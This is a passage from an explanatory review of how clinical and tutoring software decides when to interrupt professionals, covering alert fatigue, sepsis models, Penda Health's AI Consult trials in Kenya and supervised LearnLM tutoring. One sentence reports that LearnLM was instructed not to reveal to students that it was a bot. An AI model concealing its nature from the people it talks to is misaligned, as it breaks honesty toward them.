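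Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. If the 30% drop held for each added reminder, two more per visit would cut acceptance to 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of its former level and double the threshold in the interruption rule.

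Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians were overloaded or had grown used to the alerts. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how they responded. New reminders generally didn't lose their effect over time either. Of the six they could follow, only one started with a high response that then dropped. It was a flu vaccine reminder, and many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to be conclusive, and in an earlier study the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

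The study was observational, and clinicians who get more reminders may also get less relevant ones, so the 30% figure may overstate the effect of volume. One result points the other way, since clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains this result.

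Clinicians who had overridden the first drug warning about a patient overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time. Software could record the first response and repeat the warning only if a new prescription or test result changed the risk.

More recent alerts for painkillers suggest that doctors will keep reading warnings that give them new information. Some patients have genes that make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory drugs, which a doctor can't see by looking at them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about such patients. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had been prescribed such a drug before, but only about 4% otherwise. Perhaps they reasoned that a patient who had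 taken the drug safely before could take it again.

More forceful alerts get more response. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The hospital set the level by the kind of problem, so the force of the alert can't explain the whole gap. A stopped prescription also doesn't show that the alert was right. Mandatory alerts made up fewer than 3% of all alerts, and doctors might well have found ways round them if they had been as common as reminders.

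Alerts cause similar problems in bedside monitoring. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four were mixed. Some nursing staff had switched the alarms off altogether.

### Sepsis alerts that failed and succeeded

An accurate alert may still not help patients. The first Epic Sepsis Model, which has been superseded but was still used by more than 100 organisations in August 2025, failed on accuracy alone. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%) and that most of its alerts were false (positive predictive value 12%). The second version did better at all four health systems in the 2026 test,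 but that test wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died.

The best-known success is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) rates the study at serious risk of bias because clinicians may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or when the ward has more staff. Either factor could affect survival regardless of the software.

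The evidence is somewhat better for COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes for 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments began sending the model's alerts to nurses. Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full standard set of sepsis care rose by 5 points, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*. The analysis adjusted for season, patient mix and longer trends, but a before-and-after study can't fully separate the software's effect from that of other improvements in the same period.

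COMPOSER is also designed to label a case "indeterminate" when the data are faulty or unlike its training data, an unusual approach described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021). This should reduce false alarms from bad data, though a patient with an indeterminate label may still have sepsis.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial in which four children's emergency departments in Colorado switched on a machine-learning alert at different times, in random order. The alert rarely fired, and staff found it valuable and unobtrusive. But with the alert on, 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis received antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% when it was off. The estimate was imprecise,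 so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

In an interview in CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* (2025), researchers Bajaj and Scott pointed out that the hospitals had been improving their sepsis care for ten years. The staff may already have recognised most of the children the software flagged. This suggests correcting the interruption rule so that p is the probability of an error the professional would not otherwise catch. An alert can be right every time and still have a p close to zero. The Colorado alert might therefore do more in a hospital with weaker triage, as Bajaj and Scott suggest.

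Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes a much larger trial of alerts based on a simple rule, without machine learning, that used breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Five Saudi hospitals showed the alerts on some wards and hid them on others, covering 60,055 patients. Adjusted mortality was 15% lower with visible alerts, but the raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic and the mix of patients changed over time, so the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model adjusted for those changes.

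In the Saudi trial, nurses and doctors each acknowledged more than 70% of the visible alerts, but only 14% of patients with a visible alert had a lactate test, a common check for sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% of those whose alert was hidden. Acknowledgement is therefore a poor measure of whether staff act on an alert, though some patients will not have needed the test. False alarms can waste time, and they may also harm patients by leading to overtreatment. Patients with visible alerts had 30% higher odds of a *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment.

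Some hospitals have tried to make alerts more effective by changing what happens after them. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. After automatic calls began, fewer inpatients died and the team went out more often. Nobody had to notice a pop-up first, but the extra calls took up the team's time when other patients may have needed it.

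Another hospital alert prompted a short meeting between a nurse and a doctor. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be similar in other ways. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the share of patients whose care had to be stepped up was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold. This is fairly good evidence for the alert and the meeting together, but only for patients near the threshold, and it doesn't show what the alert would have done alone.

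### Mid-task or at a natural break

The AI can also use the interruption rule to choose between interrupting now and later. Waiting is worthwhile if the interruption will be less disruptive later and the delay does little harm. A warning about a drug interaction can usually wait until the doctor has finished entering the order, because the patient hasn't taken the drug yet, but a warning that a patient has stopped breathing has to come immediately.

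LookOut delayed its offers of help until the user had probably finished reading. Horvitz recorded how long several users looked at a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with the length of the message and then levelled off at several seconds. LookOut could use a standard delay based on these studies or learn an individual user's habits.

Finding a natural break is harder in a clinic. Clinicians usually open a patient's record for a specific reason, so that moment is often not a break, even though it looks like one to a programmer because the previous task has ended. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a record. One had opened a chart "with a very specific goal" and didn't want to update the patient's resuscitation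 status just then. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this timing may have contributed to the overrides in their study, where most of the reminders appeared when the clinician opened the record.

The same interviewee wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day wondering about them. Such an alert replaces repeated checks with one message when the doctor can act. An interruption can therefore sometimes reduce the attention a doctor spends, which would make C negative.

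Hospital figures are a poor guide to lessons and therapy sessions, where an interruption also takes some of the adult's attention away from the learner or patient. A prompt is much more disruptive while a child is explaining something than when the child has just started a new exercise. A message may still be useful after the session if it concerns next week's plan rather than something the therapist should say now. Teachers also want control over their lessons, which is another reason to let them choose when prompts may appear.

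### Advice on request and advice offered unasked

Software that gives advice only on request avoids unwanted interruptions. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) describes a hospital where several kinds of medication check appeared only when a doctor pressed a button. Most of the alerts were technically correct, but many were irrelevant to the particular patient. Doctors who find mostly irrelevant advice may stop pressing the button, so advice given on request still needs to fit the patient.

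The greater weakness of advice on request is that people ask for help only when they suspect they need it. A doctor who has forgotten about a patient's allergy has no reason to ask. Advice on request suits questions the professional already has in mind, such as the right dose for a patient with weak kidneys, while unprompted warnings suit serious errors that people commonly make without noticing. LookOut had a setting between the two, in which it waited for the user to click but displayed a small red tick whenever it would otherwise have acted. The user could point at the icon to see what it proposed.

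A language model can answer a question and then add a concern, which makes the choice of when to interrupt less mechanical. Kim and colleagues trained models to start each answer with a marker that commits them to either answering only the question or volunteering something more. For example, if a clinician asks the model to confirm a list of medications and the patient is allergic to one of them, the model should point out the allergy. The method scored 96.5% on tasks that called for initiative, against 95.0% for ordinary training. The gain is small, and the test used written cases with tasks that another language model had composed. The test shows that a model can learn which cases call for a comment, but it did not measure how many comments a clinician would tolerate in a day.

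Unasked help may also cut short a useful struggle for students. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, a narrow majority (52.4%) of 330 secondary school students in China wanted an AI mathematics tutor to start with small hints if it could detect that they were stuck. Another 24.2% wanted help only on request, 20.3% welcomed unasked reminders or help, and 3.0% rejected any unasked intervention. These are preferences about an imagined tutor, and the students might learn more from a different policy or change their minds after a week of hints.

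Nearly three quarters of the students wanted help when they were stuck partway through a problem, but only 23% wanted it when they were distracted. Many already had their own ways to recover their concentration, such as taking a break or listening to music. Better timing would require the tutor to watch them more closely. About 75% would let it use the steps of their solutions and 55% how long they had been stuck, but only 35% would let it track whether they were paying attention.

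## Graded warnings in practice: AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried giving its clinicians advice both on request and unprompted. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend another year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe independently. AI Consult, the decision-support tool in Penda's electronic records, sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and displays the model's comments.

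*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that Penda already had. From 2019, that system gave officers reminders based on decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, the reminders raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But they covered only conditions that had a decision tree, whereas a language model can comment on any visit.

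### From a button to a background check

Version 1 of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. An officer clicked a button, chose a type of feedback and read the answer. Korom and colleagues reported that it was used in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports from the system's logs that use rose from 4% to 47% over the first eight months, so the 60% probably describes a later period.

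Officers tended not to click the button when a case looked familiar. Obong’o and colleagues conclude that overconfident clinicians will underuse this kind of tool, and they recommend looking for alternatives.

Version 2 arrived in January 2025. It checks every visit in the background and returns one of three colours:

- **Green** means that the model found no problem. A tick appears and the officer carries on.
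- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell rings on the screen, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. A pop-up appears, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

An early design had only the red pop-ups and could not flag moderate problems without interrupting officers. It also showed nothing when it found no problems, so officers waited in case a warning was coming, a delay that the green tick removed.

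Penda also had to decide when the software should call the model. It first considered doing so only when the officer sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because the officer had often already explained the next steps to the patient and it was awkward to change them. But if the software called the model too early, its comments were about notes the officer was still writing. Penda chose to have the software call the model when the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves out of it.

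This rule could create a loop of red alerts. If a red pop-up about an earlier part of the visit appeared while an officer was typing clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it sent the half-written notes to the model. The model could return another red alert about what was missing, and acknowledging that alert triggered another check. Engineers found the loop in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering the model.

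Other problems appeared only in real clinics. When many officers used the tool at once, replies came too slowly to be useful until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers also usually wrote up a visit afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit instead, which was a major change for some.

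### Thresholds written in words

The interruption rule in the previous section needs a numerical threshold, but AI Consult sets its thresholds in words. They are part of the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each set of notes. For every stage of the visit, the prompt defines the three colours and gives examples of each. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Penda adjusted the thresholds by changing the definitions and examples. It added examples so that missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, would produce a red alert, because an officer can't choose tests sensibly without them. Missing details of the patient's history also produced red alerts at first. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer histories than officers normally take, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering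 an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

A clinic can change such a threshold in an afternoon without retraining the model, but nobody can tell from it how probable or how serious an error must be before the officer sees a pop-up. Korom and colleagues present Penda's ability to switch models as a strength, but a different model might apply the same words more or less strictly, so Penda would need to check the number of alerts again.

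The colours corresponded to the quality of care. When independent physicians reviewed the notes, they found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The pattern was similar for diagnosis and history-taking, but errors in the choice of tests did not differ by colour. An officer who took a green tick as a guarantee would therefore have missed an error in about a third of those treatment plans, a form of automation bias known as an omission error.

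### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without displaying them. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits. (The true total is probably 39,579. The paper counts 20,589 visits in the group with the tool and 18,990 in the other, but OpenAI gives the first number as 20,859, and the headline total matches that version, which seems to have two digits swapped.)

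A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a settling-in month, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

These are relative reductions. The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 57% to 49%. The reduction is considerable, but the physicians still found errors in about half of the treatment plans.

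Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence that officers learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. Officers may also have learned to write notes that trigger fewer alerts, and both kinds of learning probably contributed to the fall. When language models rated the visits instead of physicians, the reduction in treatment errors was larger (22% with GPT-4.1). Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had already been checking the officers' notes.

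Even 35% is a high rate of mandatory alerts. In the hospital with three levels of prescription alert, mandatory alerts worked well but made up less than 3% of the total. Some of Penda's officers complained of alert fatigue, and one reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence for the software:

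- The physicians judged the notes, not the visits. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better.
- The physicians often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error, measured by kappa, was only between 0.22 and 0.29.
- Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.
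- Officers with the tool spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

The headline result reflects coaching as well as the software. In the first month, officers often ignored the red alerts. The final check was still red in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in shadow mode, where nobody could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals, and told officers how their rate of unresolved red alerts ranked against their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20%, while in shadow mode it stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% afterwards.

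Of the paper's 18 authors, ten worked for Penda and seven for OpenAI, so almost all had an interest in a good result. OpenAI also made the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The blinded ratings and the comparison group offer some protection against bias, and the paper reports the longer visits and the lack of a clear benefit to patients, but an independent trial was still needed.

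### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without version 2, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

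The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know whether the officer had used the tool, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

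Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish any benefit.

The tool looks slightly harmful before adjustment (an odds ratio of about 1.08) and helpful after it. This can happen when one group has a larger share of its patients in clinics where treatment fails more often. The table shows an invented example with two clinics.

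| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3%) | 16 in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool than without it, because most of the patients whose clinicians used it attended clinic A, where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic.

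The real trial was unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and there were only 103 officers, so imbalances this large are unsurprising. The paper doesn't report failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The estimated effect pointed towards a benefit in 14 of the 16 clinics, which supports the explanation.

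Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher in the tool group. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it shouldn't be quoted as a count. It is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

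The trial was too small to establish whether the tool reduces failures. It was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The comparison may also understate the effect, because officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned, and many of those without the tool had probably used version 1 the year before.

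### Better notes, similar patients

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These gains are much clearer than any effect on patients. But officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions, so a better plan in the notes doesn't always mean that the officer did something different.

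Narrower measures of care showed little improvement. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and there was no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Antibiotic costs were about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The full range of times suggests that consultations with the tool were slightly longer, but the difference was much smaller than the three-minute gap in the earlier study. The two studies may have measured time differently.

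Officers made better plans, but their patients did not do noticeably better. One explanation is that many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, who also co-authored the trial, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The two studies support this. In the first, physicians found errors in about half of the treatment plans, but in the second, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Most of those errors can't have mattered much within two weeks. Some may matter later, since untreated high blood pressure, for example, takes years to cause harm.

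### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, about 92% in total. It rated another 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as plainly unsafe and inappropriate.

Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. That percentage is of all 1,000 decisions, including those to follow the advice, not just the overrides. The paper's flow diagram allows a breakdown.

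| Officer's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Officers did not fully follow the advice in 805 cases, and the panel disagreed with that decision in 701 of them (87%). The panel disagreed with 92% of outright rejections. The overrides therefore look worse than they would from the 71.6% figure alone.

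However, in most of the unjustified decisions (487 of 716), the officer did some of what the alert recommended. One reason may be that a single alert often contains several recommendations. In an example from Korom and colleagues, a two-year-old's blood test showed anaemia, which the officer had left out of the diagnosis. The red alert recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering iron studies and including anaemia in the management plan. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final notes list no new tests. If many partial responses were like this one, Penda could make alerts more effective by putting the most important step first or letting officers accept each step separately.

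The panel's verdicts also have limits. The physicians worked from written records, which may have left out an officer's good reason for not following the advice, such as a patient who refused a test or had already left. They had also rated the advice as sound, which may have inclined them to see any departure from it as a mistake.

Advice can be "safe and appropriate" and still not be worth an interruption. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, which is broadly consistent with the panel's 92%.

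### Leaving the last word to the clinician

Penda's officers always make the final decision, and the red-alert figures are the strongest evidence against this arrangement. If red alerts had been binding, officers would have had to reverse 701 departures from the alerts that the panel thought wrong, but also 104 that it thought right.

The panel rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse, so at least 22 of the 104 justified departures were from advice that it considered safe and appropriate. Good general advice can still be wrong for a particular patient, and the officer may be the only one who can notice.

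Binding alerts would also require officers to act on the model's mistakes. If 35% of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of these alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, as in the trial, officers would have to follow bad advice in nearly 6,000 visits a year. By the same rough calculation, they now depart from red alerts without justification in about 98,000 visits. The low rate of treatment failure suggests that most of those departures do little harm in the short term, but nobody has measured how much harm following the bad advice would do.

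The case for giving clinicians the last word assumes that they can tell good advice from bad. Evidence from version 1 casts doubt on this. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which officers had asked for advice. The reviewers found that the model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and that the final record reflected it in 67 of those (58%). They also found that officers took up only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

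The two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 22% appears to be the 118 visits in which the advice removed or reduced a risk, divided by all 547 visits in which the officer's first notes contained one. The reviewers found that in many of the most serious cases, the advice supported a mistake already in the officer's notes, so following it meant changing nothing. Officers may therefore simply have tended to keep what they had already written, rather than being drawn to bad advice. This tendency would also explain much of the response to red alerts, since acting on one nearly always means changing something.

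If so, coaching might do more good than binding alerts. Penda's officers made the final decisions throughout the first study, and their rate of unresolved red alerts still fell by almost half. The trial, by contrast, added no incentives to use the tool. But the rate Penda used to rank its officers counts every unresolved red alert against them, including those they were right to reject, so officers who want a good ranking have a reason to follow bad advice too. A clinic that uses such a measure could have a senior clinician review a sample of the rejected alerts and remove the justified rejections from the count.

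## Approving, editing and reviewing what the AI writes

Penda's clinical officers wrote their own notes and often changed little after AI Consult commented on them. Under case-by-case approval, the AI writes a draft first, and the professional accepts, edits or replaces it. If people tend to leave existing text alone, they will tend to keep the AI's draft, including its mistakes.

Much depends on how the approval screen works. In some systems the draft is already in the message box and one click sends it. In others the AI's text appears as a suggestion beside an empty box. In others still, the professional sees nothing from the AI until they ask for it.

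### LearnLM in five UK schools

Eedi is an online mathematics platform where students answer multiple-choice questions and can chat with human tutors. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) connected the platform to LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports their seven-week randomised trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

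Whenever one of the 91 students in the control group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform showed a pre-written hint. The other 74 students instead got a chat with one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor would write alone or supervise LearnLM. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message and the tutor revised it until they would have been happy to send it as their own. Students knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same either way, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot.

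The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unedited. Most of the 926 edits were small, with a median of 59 characters. Tutors made 44.3% of the edits to adjust the pacing, typically because a student had found the answer and LearnLM's draft asked them to explain it. Another 33.6% made a draft clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. Tutors deleted emojis, which one tutor thought came across as fake. They also liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt contained nothing about past sessions.

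The table gives the success rates, adjusted for the students' earlier performance.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the next topic, students helped by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those helped by tutors working alone. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, meaning that, given the data and the statistical model, the true difference has a 95% probability of being in that range. The team puts the probability of any advantage at 93.6%. This evidence is promising but not firm. It comes from 328 supervised chats and 376 with tutors working alone, and the students attempted the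 next topic on the same day, so it is little evidence of what they remembered a month later. Google and Eedi were also testing their own product.

No student chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial compares a tutor with a tutor plus LearnLM. The better results could come from the model's questions, the tutors' edits, or the combination. Students with LearnLM may also have had more tutoring, since supervised chats averaged 5.1 minutes and unaided ones 3.9 in a role-play that the team ran afterwards. Some of LearnLM's benefit probably reached the unaided chats too, which would shrink the measured gap. Three of the five tutors interviewed had learned from LearnLM's drafts and may have used what they learned when writing alone. Separating these effects would take a group of students with an unsupervised AI, which raises the safety worries that led the team to appoint supervisors.

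### What an approval rate measures

The 74.4% figure shows that experienced teachers were willing to take responsibility for most of LearnLM's drafts without changing them. It doesn't show that the drafts were right, because a tutor who reads a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it without reading.

The team reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. But the tutors looked for errors among the drafts they had edited, so the count omits any error that a tutor approved without noticing. One of the five drafts gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3 by changing one character. The trial's broader figure, 76.4% of drafts approved with "zero or minimal edits", therefore includes a draft with a mathematical error.

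A typical supervised chat had about eight turns. If each turn were a draft with an independent 74.4% chance of approval, only 9% of chats (0.744 to the eighth power) would need no editing. Edits probably cluster in difficult chats, so the true share needing no editing is likely to be higher, but a tutor could not safely have ignored most conversations. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) interprets the results as a sign that even models trained for teaching may need human oversight to judge what a student needs. The edits partly support this, but most of them spared students frustration rather than misinformation, and a school might accept some frustration in return for many more hours of tutoring.

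Supervision can provide those hours only if it saves labour. In the role-play, six tutors acted as students and started new chats every minute until the tutor on duty pressed a help button or a student had waited for over a minute. Tutors handled 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. Because supervised chats were longer, the number of chats per hour rose by much less, from an estimated 35.4 to 41.2, and the cost per chat fell from about £1.00 to £0.86. The role-play measured how many chats a tutor could keep moving, but not how many a tutor could properly check, which may be fewer.

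A school could also have its tutors help students directly instead of reading AI messages. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), students practised with adaptive software. Remote tutors visited each lower-scoring student for about seven and a half minutes per session and helped the others on request. Students mastered 36% more skills than with the software alone, though the study compared spring with the previous autumn rather than comparing randomised groups.

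### Suggestions instead of drafts

Tutor CoPilot leaves the writing to the tutor. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the tutors at an American company that teaches mathematics by chat. Their analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 students aged roughly 8 to 12. The tool displayed suggestions only when a tutor clicked a button. It then offered three possible replies, which the tutor could edit, regenerate, swap for another teaching strategy or ignore.

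Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. Among students of the lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

Tutors used it only about once per session, with just over 2,000 clicks in 2,014 sessions. LearnLM, by contrast, drafted every message in a supervised chat. A gain of 4 points is surprisingly large for so little use. Tutors may have clicked at the moments that mattered most, or picked up good questions and reused them without clicking. The gain should be read with caution, because Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by end-of-year mathematics scores and switched to the lesson tests when tutors' and students' exposure to it proved uneven.

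Suggestions have a built-in safeguard because they reach the student only if the tutor acts. But as with AI Consult's first version, they can't help a user who sees no need to click. The tutors who gained most from the suggestions may also have been the least able to recognise a bad one.

FeedbackWriter, a tool for marking essays, falls between a draft and a suggestion. It shows the marker the AI's comments without being asked, but leaves the final comment boxes and scores for the marker to fill in. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the tool in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For the first essay, a random half of the students got feedback from teaching assistants who used the tool, and the other half got feedback from teaching assistants working without it. The groups swapped for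 the second essay.

Students who got the AI-assisted feedback wrote revisions that were half a standard deviation better, roughly the difference between an average student and one at the 70th percentile. They did no better on a test afterwards. A comment such as "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" can help a student fix a paragraph without teaching them much about taxes. Revisions improved more when the assistants adopted more of the AI's criticisms, but the assistants chose which ones to adopt, so the essays with many adopted comments may have differed in other ways.

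The tutor can also get the AI's advice after the session, when there is no message left to approve. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) tested written reports to student tutors about how they had taught. Fourteen of the 17 tutors interviewed found the report's suggestions useful. One suggestion was to ask "what questions do you have?" instead of "any questions?". Tutors used more of the recommended techniques, and learners reasoned aloud more. Tutors described trying to talk less, but the measured balance of talk did not change. Professionals' beliefs about what they have changed are therefore weak evidence. This matters for the clinical studies below because many of their favourable results come from surveys.

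### Drafted replies to patients

Patients now send their doctors many messages through online portals, and hospitals have introduced AI that drafts replies. A clinician can start from the draft or write a new reply.

Clinicians use little of the text that AI drafts for their replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts had raised the rate from 12% to 20%. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 replies, but only 227 of those, a quarter of all replies, kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives a typical example, in which a doctor replaced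 a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply.

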